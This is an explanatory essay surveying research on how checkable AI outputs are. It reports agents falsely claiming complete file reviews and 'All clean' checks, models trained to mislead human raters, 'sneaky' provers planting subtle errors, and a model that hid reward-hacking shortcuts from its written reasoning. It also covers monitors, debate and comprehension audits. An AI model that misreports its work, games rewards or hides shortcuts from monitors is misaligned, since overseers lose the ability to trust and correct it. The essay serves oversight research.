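Someone who skips the log has to rely on the agent's own report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how closely such reports match what agents did. They gave twelve AI models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit. All the files fit within the amount of text each model could handle at once. Software checked which files the agent had opened. The check was lenient, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen one line that appeared in no other file.

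Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely reported a complete review. It didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%. Even if agents reported a complete review in all 366 runs where they opened every file, only 47% of the 775 reports of a complete review would have been accurate.

The false claims also concealed defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that opened every file failed to report 32.4% of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review failed to report 58.2%. Agents that admitted a gap failed to report even more, 76.8%, but anyone reading their reports would know that the review was unfinished.

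Agents covered more files when they were made to delegate work to other agents, but they didn't report incomplete reviews more honestly. Depending on the model, they still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those reports. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) also found false or unsupported claims in reports on real programming work. It compared 435 reports with records of what the agents had done and found at least one such claim in 162 of them (37.2%). Many of these reports described real work but also claimed more than the agent had done, like a pull request description that doesn't match its diff.

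In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong copy of the project, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. In another case, the agent reported that a code check was "All clean." It had filtered the check's output down to a line that showed only how many files were checked and that no fixes were applied. That line appears even when the check finds errors, and a later check found one.

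A reader who saw that line next to "All clean" could have noticed that it didn't support the claim. Yang and colleagues suggest that a report should put the relevant record beside each claim, state the conditions of any test and list what the agent has not checked. They haven't tested whether this improves people's decisions. Some companies already require agents to attach evidence.

Software can do some of the comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on the AI model GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the records. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the faithful ones. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.7% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. The detector also raised d', which measures how well the two kinds of claim are told apart regardless of how many are flagged, from about 2.0 to about 3.1.

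A report can also be accurate and still omit a decision the user would have wanted to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is supposed to count an answer as right only if it matches exactly, but switches to accepting answers with a similar meaning. The scores then measure something else, although the program still runs and passes its existing tests. Evidence of such a change may be scattered across messages, code and tool results.

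Sun and colleagues built a tool that groups related evidence before an AI monitor looks for decisions the user should check. In most of their tests with eight models, the grouping helped the monitor identify the decisions and find the evidence for them. A monitor like this points the user to a few places in a long trace, so the user doesn't have to read everything or rely on the agent to choose what to mention.

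### When the tools mislead the agent

A report can match the log and still be wrong, because agents rely on messages from their tools, and those messages can mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines an AI research assistant for a historical archive at the Pilsudski Institute in New York. When the agent searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned a list that began "Found 20 document(s)". The archive held 4,772 matching documents, but the tool could return only 20 at a time and its message didn't mention the limit.

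An agent that reads this message may tell the user that the archive has 20 documents from 1920. A person who checks that claim against the log will find the same number, and so will an AI verifier, a model that checks whether an agent's answer agrees with the tool's output.

Jeffries tested four kinds of misleading message in 1,200 runs with three AI models. Each case paired the same tool result with a misleading message and a clear one. The clear message for 1920 stated that the agent was seeing the first 20 of 4,772 documents. In a separate test, three AI verifiers judged the same false answers alongside each version of the message. The table gives the share of agents' answers that contained an unsupported claim and the number of times a verifier accepted a false answer.

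| What the misleading message left out | Unsupported claims, misleading message | Unsupported claims, clear message | False acceptances, misleading message | False acceptances, clear message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search covered only part of a long text | 100% | 8% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| More documents matched than the tool returned | 62% | 0% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
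| The number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

For the first three kinds of message, clearer wording reversed all 90 of the verifiers' judgments. The false answers stayed the same, so the change must have come from the message. The agents' own answers also improved, but the missing facts may not explain all of that improvement, because some of the clear messages also told the agent how to handle the information.

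Clear wording barely helped when the user asked for the number of a scanned page and the tool's output contained only a document number. The right response was to report that the page number was missing, but only 7 of 120 answers given after a clear message did this. The mistake is also hard to catch by looking up the number, because the archive numbers documents and scans separately, and nearly every document number is also the number of some unrelated scan. The lookup therefore brings up a real page from the wrong item.

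Jeffries also tested whether verifiers could catch false answers if they had the missing facts. Two verifiers judged each of 46 answers that agents had written after receiving misleading messages about search coverage or the number of matches.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted with tool output only | Accepted with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
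| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

When the verifiers had only the tool's output, changing the question made no real difference. Giving them the facts helped somewhat, but they rejected every false answer only when they were also judging whether the answer was correct. A reviewer who checks only whether a report agrees with its log is answering the narrower question, and can approve a false report even after reading the log correctly.

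The experiment covered one archive's tools and tested AI verifiers, not people, but the problem also occurs elsewhere. Jeffries wrote a prompt that has a coding agent look for misleading messages in a system's source code. Searches using the prompt found such messages in two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. OpenClaw's developers have since accepted a fix.

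## How training makes outputs easier or harder to check

A developer can fix a misleading tool message by rewriting it, but changing how a language model writes means changing what its training rewards. Suppose a company trains an AI system to report on supplier contracts. The company could reward a report when a busy rater approves it, when its figures match the contracts, or when a weaker AI model can tell it from a wrong report written to look just as good.

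If the company rewards approval, a report that wrongly gives Harrow 54 days can score as well as a correct one if it sounds right. Rewarding correct figures penalizes that mistake but gives the system no reason to show where a figure came from. Rewarding reports that a weaker model can check should make the reports easier to follow, but it may also make the system less accurate.

### Training on human approval

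The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of outputs, and a second AI model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the language model to score highly with the reward model. Raters give an output a higher rating when they miss its errors, so this training can make errors more convincing.

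*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after the training.

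The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people accepted. It covers only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Approval by a reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Approval by a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
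| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased the number of answers the models got right, but it made people more likely to accept wrong ones. On the reading task, training with a reward model built for that task raised false acceptance by 24.1 percentage points, and people then misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. In programming, false acceptance rose by 18.3 points.

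Three researchers later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage. When the researchers had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged about 88% of them too short to settle the question. A model trained on such passages can hardly learn to answer correctly, so the main way for it to score higher is to sound more persuasive.

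The three researchers then corrected the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle the extra text, and had it reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from about 50% to over 70%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had slipped as the reward rose.

They also cut the passages again while keeping the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original model didn't improve, but it can't be the only reason accuracy fell. The newer model or the new instructions must also have made a difference, which suggests the original result was fragile.

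They corrected only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human judgments, so nobody knows how many wrong answers people would accept from the corrected model. The original team replied that it had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people short of time can't check a long text either. The paper doesn't mention that withholding the passage was deliberate. A developer would normally give a reward model the information it needs, so the reading results are poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The results do suggest that when the judge can't see the source, training can produce wrong arguments that fool even people who can see it.

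The programming result has fewer flaws. The model saw an incomplete description of roughly a third of the programming problems, and a limit on length may have favored dense code, but the three researchers doubted that this accounted for most of the effect. The reward was a stand-in for human approval. In a pilot study, people judging programs had written an average of 2.4 simple tests each, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available.

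After this training, some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that a person wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test. The later programs also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that a reader can check one at a time. People found these programs hard to read and relied on their tests instead. The training also reduced the common slips that people look for first, but many of the errors remained.

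### Training on correct answers alone

One remedy is to reward a model only when its final answer is correct. Wen and colleagues also tried this, and the resulting models misled people far less often when they were wrong. But this reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the model's working.

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

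To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave 75 people up to 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. People could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when the solutions came from the initial model, which had learned from human-written math. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model. The decline was greatest on problems the model often got wrong, where a reviewer is most needed.

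Part of the decline may come from length, since a longer solution is harder to finish reading in 45 seconds. The time limit isn't unrealistic, because reviewers at work are often short of time too, but the experiment doesn't show how well people would do without one.

### The prover–verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues then tried rewarding solutions that a weaker model could check. They adapted the prover–verifier game, in which a strong model, the prover, writes solutions and a weaker one, the verifier, judges them.

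- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Completeness and soundness both matter because a verifier, like a human reviewer, could avoid one kind of mistake by accepting or rejecting everything. The verifier gives a solution z to a problem x a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. Completeness requires every solution the prover writes to have a correct answer and v(x, z) = 1. Soundness requires v(x, z) = 0 for every incorrect solution from any prover in the same family.

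Testing soundness requires trying to fool the verifier, so the prover has two roles. In both, it tries to write solutions that the verifier accepts, but they should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The same language model plays both roles, and in the sneaky role it gets an extra instruction to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

Training alternates between the two models:

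1. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, using problems with known answers.
2. They train the prover in both roles against that verifier, on different problems.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting points and begin the next round.

The paper proves that in an idealized version of the game, completeness and soundness both hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome. In a stable outcome, the verifier first commits to a way of judging, the prover responds as well as it can, and neither gains by changing. Real language models don't meet the proof's assumptions, so the researchers aimed for a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool.

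### How the reward works

Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the problem about the office order, where the correct total is $284.60, and the verifier's scores for them average 0.5. In practice, the scores can be any number, positive or negative. The researchers subtract the average from each score. If a solution scores above average, its reward is the difference when it suits the prover's role and the negative of the difference when it doesn't. Any other solution gets a reward of −1.

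| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, with the discount taken off everything | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and rambling | −1.2 | −1.7 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a correct solution that is hard to follow receives less reward than a convincing wrong one. This gives the prover a strong reason to be clear, but it breaks a condition of the proof, which assumes that a solution suited to the role always receives more reward than one that isn't.

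The researchers also tried a reward that always put the role first, but it worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to recognize errors.

The next round of verifier training uses the sneaky prover's successes. The verifier learns from pairs of solutions, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert their scores into the probability that each is the correct one. If the clear correct solution scores 2.0 and the wrong one scores 1.0, the formula gives the correct solution a 73% chance. After training on more solutions with misapplied discounts, the verifier might score the wrong one at −0.8, which raises the chance to 94%. The wrong solution's score is now below average and earns the sneaky prover a reward of −1, so the prover has to find a less obvious mistake.

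In one of the paper's examples, an early sneaky solution to a problem about a lemonade stall speculated about the seller's relatives instead of working out how many glasses were left. A later sneaky solution calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet of wall with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. It divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and rounded up to four gallons instead of three. This raised the share for each of the two people splitting the cost from $75 to $100. Every other step was right, so a reader had to redo the division to find the error.

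### What happened to the human checkers

Training against a verifier also helped people check solutions, although no person took part in the training. Over successive rounds, the people with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the initial model's, and many more were correct.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is weaker. People judged them less accurately in later rounds, which fits the idea that the errors were getting subtler. But this result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Only ten people took part, with a minute per solution, and they saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could explain the decline, though practice should have had the opposite effect. The paper's abstract reports the decline without mentioning that the study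 may be flawed.

The same pilot tested a simpler method, which assigned the prover no role and rewarded it according to the verifier's score, whether or not its answer was right. This resembles training on approval, except that the researchers kept retraining the verifier on the prover's latest errors. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. It is therefore unclear whether a better verifier is enough to make solutions clearer to people when training rewards only approval.

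The results also depended on how much weaker the verifier was. The researchers measured size by the computing power used in initial training.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable, and solutions were often wrong and hard to follow |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover took longer to fool the verifier |
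| Equal | Solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, a prover solving a problem about a father's age repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" and then gave the answer as 385 dollars instead of 45 years. A verifier that weak may be unable to recognize a good solution at all. When the two models are the same size, the sneaky prover may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers hadn't fully tuned the training for each size, so some of these failures might be avoidable.

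The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky provers. After the initial round, none of the three attacks fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Two of the three could fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until the fourth round. Other attacks might have worked, and the researchers had no simple way to test them all.

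The method also needs problems with known answers. A company could train on old contracts whose terms it had already confirmed, but it may have no correct answers for work such as judging a business plan. The researchers hoped that a model that learned to write clearly on math problems would also do so in other subjects, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

### The legibility tax

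The checkable model was less accurate than the one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a loss of 20 percentage points, with 60% of answers correct for the checkable model and 80% for the other.

A loss of accuracy that large can outweigh the benefit of easier checking. Suppose reviewers see 100 solutions from the more accurate model, approve all 80 correct ones and catch half of the 20 errors. Of the 90 solutions they approve, 10 are wrong, or 11.1%. The checkable model would make 40 errors, and reviewers would have to catch 81% of them to match that error rate. Even then, they would have only 60 correct solutions instead of 80.

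The figures come from 2024 models and easy problems, so they don't show how large the tax would be today. Kirchner and colleagues also thought their method might exaggerate it, because the prover had to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Writing for a weak verifier may have limited how it could work on the problem. They suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the result into a clear explanation.

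### Training a separate translator

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a model, the solver, only to get answers right. They then left it unchanged and trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that a smaller verifier could check. The translator also had two roles. In the faithful role, it had to keep the solver's answer. In the sneaky role, it was given the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a wrong one.

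| Model | Correct answers on 1,024 math problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and explain together | 22.3% |

The translator lost almost no accuracy because it kept the solver's answers 99.8% of the time. This doesn't show that the translations were easier to check, and the evidence for that is weaker. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured. Kim and Lee didn't test these translations on people.

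The comparison with the joint model may also be unfair, because that model had to write its explanation without reasoning about the problem first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its low score. All the models were small and old by 2026 standards.

A translation also can't show a reviewer how the solver reached its answer. It is a new argument for the same conclusion, so it may be sound even if the solver guessed. A sound argument is enough for a reviewer who only needs to know whether the answer is right, but not for one checking whether an agent followed the rules.

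When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, as the sneaky translator does. Whether the error is caught depends on the checker, so the system still needs one that is hard to fool.

### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, but their training mostly rewards the final answer. OpenAI's 2024 result suggests that the reasoning of more capable models might be harder to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this on 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models working on math, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

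They gave two much weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's reasoning, then progressively more of it, and recorded how often the weaker models reached the correct answer. They used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so a low score wouldn't simply mean that the reasoning was wrong. The table shows six of the models, with 1 as the best rank for helping the weaker models.

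| Model | Its own accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |

More accurate models tended to be less helpful to weaker ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.39), with exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate models and also ranked first for helping weaker ones, so high accuracy doesn't have to make reasoning hard to follow. Models that wrote more tended to be more helpful, perhaps because short reasoning skips steps that a weaker model needs.

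Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether reasoning was correct, since a model that can continue reasoning may still miss a mistake in it. In math, when the reasoning came from a model ranked higher for helpfulness, the weak models caught more of the errors, and a larger share of their rejections were justified. On the logic puzzles, a larger share of their rejections were justified, but they caught no more errors. In science, after adjusting for length, the researchers found no reliable relationship between helpfulness and how well the weak models judged. A weak model can redo a step of algebra, but clear reasoning won't help it check a scientific fact it doesn't know.

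The weak models were also better at detecting planted errors than natural ones. The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 on how well they found wrong math solutions, counting both missed errors and false alarms. For GPT-OSS-120B's solutions, the score was 0.83 when the researchers had planted the error and 0.47 when the error was the model's own. For Kimi-K2-Thinking's solutions, the scores were 0.93 and 0.80. As with spreadsheets, tests with planted errors can overstate how well checkers find natural ones. The natural errors came from harder problems, though, which may explain part of the gap.

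When Roytburg and colleagues compared only correct solutions, the scores from reward models had almost no relationship with how well weaker models could follow the reasoning. The researchers didn't test human readers, and they left out leading commercial models because the companies that make them release only summaries of the reasoning.

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to train for this property directly in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. They cut a model's reasoning off partway and had three other models finish it. The first model earned a reward each time another model reached the same answer as it did, whether or not that answer was right.

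They then tested whether the model's reasoning disclosed what had influenced its answer. They added a hint to a question, such as a user's guess at the answer, and looked at the cases where the model changed its answer. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, of four kinds of training on the model Qwen3-14B, averaged over four sets of reasoning problems.

| What the training rewarded | Change in accuracy | Change in how often the model credited the hint |
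|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that others can follow | −3.2 | +4.1 |
| Correct answers | +2.8 | −2.3 |
| Both, in a single reward | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| Both, in separate stages | +1.8 | +2.5 |

Using a single reward for clear reasoning and correct answers made the model worse at both. It did better when Sivakumaran and colleagues first trained it to write reasoning that others could follow, then taught it correct answers in a separate stage that didn't directly train the reasoning. As with the translator, training for clarity and correctness separately reduces the conflict between them. The gains are small, and a model can acknowledge using a hint and still make an error that a reviewer would miss.

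### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Training can also make reasoning less informative by penalizing what it reveals. Models sometimes find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected results. Models often mention such shortcuts in their reasoning, where a reviewer can look for them.

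In one training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

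Over the course of training, words and phrases related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A reviewer who relied on the model's reasoning could have thought that the problem was shrinking. If shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it left out would have risen from 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because the 26% describes features of the solutions rather than confirmed shortcuts.

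In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs.

Kirchner and colleagues warned of this risk in 2024. They suggested that a translator might be safer than training a model's reasoning to be clear, because direct pressure on the reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions. Sivakumaran and colleagues did train reasoning directly, and this made the model more open about hints. But their training rewarded reasoning that others could follow, whereas Google's penalized mentioning a shortcut. A model could avoid Google's penalty by giving up the shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and a reviewer would have to inspect the solution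 itself to tell which it had done.

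## Proposals and rules that require checkable outputs

An agent can make its work easier to inspect by handing over more than the finished product. The payment program from the section on diffs should pay each supplier on the last day its contract allows, but it pays late when that day falls on a weekend. The table lists five things a company could require along with this program's code, each with an error that could remain if the agent complied.

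| What the agent hands over | Example | What the reviewer does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for each claim | A log of the program running | Compares the claims with the log | The log is genuine but covers only weekday payments |
| Tests and their results | Ten invoices, all paid on time | Looks for cases the tests left out | None of the ten falls due on a weekend |
| A specification | "No payment leaves after its due date" | Decides whether this is what the company wants | The bank takes a day to process payments |
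| A machine-checkable guarantee | A proof that the program meets the specification | Runs the checker and reads the specification | The list of terms has 54 days for Harrow |
| A critique of its own work | "New suppliers may be missing from the list" | Looks into each problem raised | The critique doesn't mention weekends |

### Logs, screenshots and test results

Some coding agents already attach evidence to their work. When OpenAI launched its Codex agent in 2025, the agent cited test results and terminal logs. Google's Antigravity, released later that year, produces what Google calls artifacts, which include plans, screenshots and recordings of the agent using a browser.

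A terminal log is better evidence than the agent's own description because the terminal, not the agent, writes it. But the agent usually chooses which commands to run and which lines to cite. The agent that reported "All clean" could have attached real output and still concealed the error. Tests have a similar problem. An agent that forgets about weekends when it writes the program may forget them again when it writes the tests, and then every test passes. A company can reduce this risk by writing some of the tests itself.

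OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommends that developers let users see an agent's actions and reasoning, and that agents get a person's approval before important actions. Google's accidental penalty is a reason not to rely on the reasoning alone, since the model in that case took more shortcuts while mentioning fewer of them.

### Specifications and guarantees

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, replaces trust in a program's author with a formal proof. The recipient sets a safety policy, such as never reading another program's memory. The author supplies a proof that the program obeys the policy, and a small checker confirms the proof before the program runs.

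*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this approach to AI systems that act in the world. This requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

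For the payment program, the world model would include the calendar and the specification would rule out late payments. A proof attempt would fail on the first due date that fell on a weekend, exposing the bug. But if the world model left out the bank's processing day, the verifier could approve a program that pays late. People still have to read the world model and the specification, just as they have to check that a Lean proof proves the right statement.

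The main objection is that most tasks have no formal specification. Nobody can state formally what makes a summary fair or a business plan sound. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes the same limit in theoretical computer science. Known methods let a weak computer efficiently check the work of a much stronger one, but only when the task is mathematically precise. Drafting a law or contract doesn't meet that requirement, because the standard is how people would interpret the text.

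A partial specification can still help. For example, a company can specify that its payment program makes no late payments, and leave people to judge whether the program does the other things it wants but can't specify.

### Critiques of an answer

When nobody can write a specification, an AI system can point out possible flaws for a person to judge. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Their measurements also suggested that models may be able to detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. A reviewer can check each flaw listed in a critique but can't tell from the list whether the model left any out.

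Guidance on what to check can also fail to help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing its answers were usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got six questions, written by GPT-4 for that particular answer, to guide their research.

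People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done about as well by accepting every answer and skipping the research.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when the answers were wrong. They often said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. That would be good evidence if their searches were likely to turn up a contradiction. But experts thought only 39% of the guiding questions for the wrong answers would point a non-expert in a useful direction. The participants were working outside their own fields, so specialists might have got more from the same guidance.

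Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an influential 2022 experiment in which people chatting with an AI model outperformed both the model alone and people working without it. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people sent none. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy can raise accuracy even if people never catch the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

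### Debate

In the version of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for different answers and a person decides which answer is right. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, human judges answered questions about passages they couldn't read in full, with help from people who could. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. However, the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A good AI model is usually right, so simply following its advice is a much stronger strategy than following that adviser's. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than with a leading model that argued for its own answer.

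Their own small test didn't find such an advantage either. They had 192 people chat with GPT-3.5 about hard questions, and also showed half of them an argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for people who saw both arguments and 69% for those who only chatted. Each side got only one turn, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates in which the sides can answer each other.

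In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a problem specific to longer debates. A dishonest debater can give a long argument in which every step looks plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step, and an honest critic would have the same difficulty. If one step in 100 is wrong and the honest debater can only guess which to challenge, the judge will see the flaw in one debate out of 100.

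Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate can work with very little human judgment under certain conditions. One debater writes out its reasoning step by step, the other disputes a step, and a person judges only that step. If a task takes T steps to solve, the honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to T log T, slightly faster than the task itself. The number of human judgments stays fixed however long the task is, so a person could assess a contract of any length by judging a small number of sentences, even if the dishonest debater had unlimited computing power.

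The proof assumes that the debaters can write out reasoning that a person could check given enough time, and can predict how a person would judge each step. It therefore gives no guarantee for an honest debater who can't tell which step a careful reader would reject. The result is theoretical, and no human judges took part.

### Testing whether people understand what they approve

A complete set of evidence is little use if the person who approves the work doesn't understand it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) therefore proposes testing whether the people who approve the work understand it. The proposal is for the companies that build the most advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Anthropic reported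 that by August 2026, Claude led 26% of its research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, a person supervises and approves the work Claude leads, but doesn't have to understand it.

In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible get short notice of a meeting, perhaps 90 minutes long, that resembles a thesis defense. They explain the design, how the code behaves, why they made particular changes and what the results showed. They can use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

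At least one person on the team must understand each important part of the work, and must have understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since experts often don't know. If the team doesn't meet this requirement, the company can't release any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the gap. A unit that repeatedly fails to meet it loses its authority to release anything.

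The audit's grading rules don't count errors of scientific judgment as failures of understanding, so a team that can explain its experiment but draws the wrong conclusion from it may pass.

The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding by sampling. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When 5% would fail, the same 17 audits have only a 58% chance, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. The formula assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they missed half, 17 audits would have about a 90% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the work would fail.

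Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that human review is declining. They compared merged pull requests from early 2024 with those from late 2025 to mid-2026 in 2,135 open-source AI projects, and treated accounts that submit pull requests in bulk separately.

| Type of pull request | Share a person reviewed | Comments per line, relative to early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | About 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% |
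| AI use detected | Typically about 8 points lower | 36% |
| From a bulk account | Below 30%, down from about 50% | Much lower, but from very few pull requests |

Much of the fall in comments per line could come from reviewers spreading the same effort over more code, though each line would still get less attention. By the end of the period, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on all that code, the rate per line would have dropped to about 35% of its old level.

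The gap between pull requests with and without AI use also disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. Some AI-written code probably went undetected. For bulk accounts, the typical review rate was 40% when the researchers counted only projects that were active throughout. These figures don't measure understanding.

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, and aim for at least 90% agreement between auditors who grade separately. They acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audits missed gaps.

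### What European law requires

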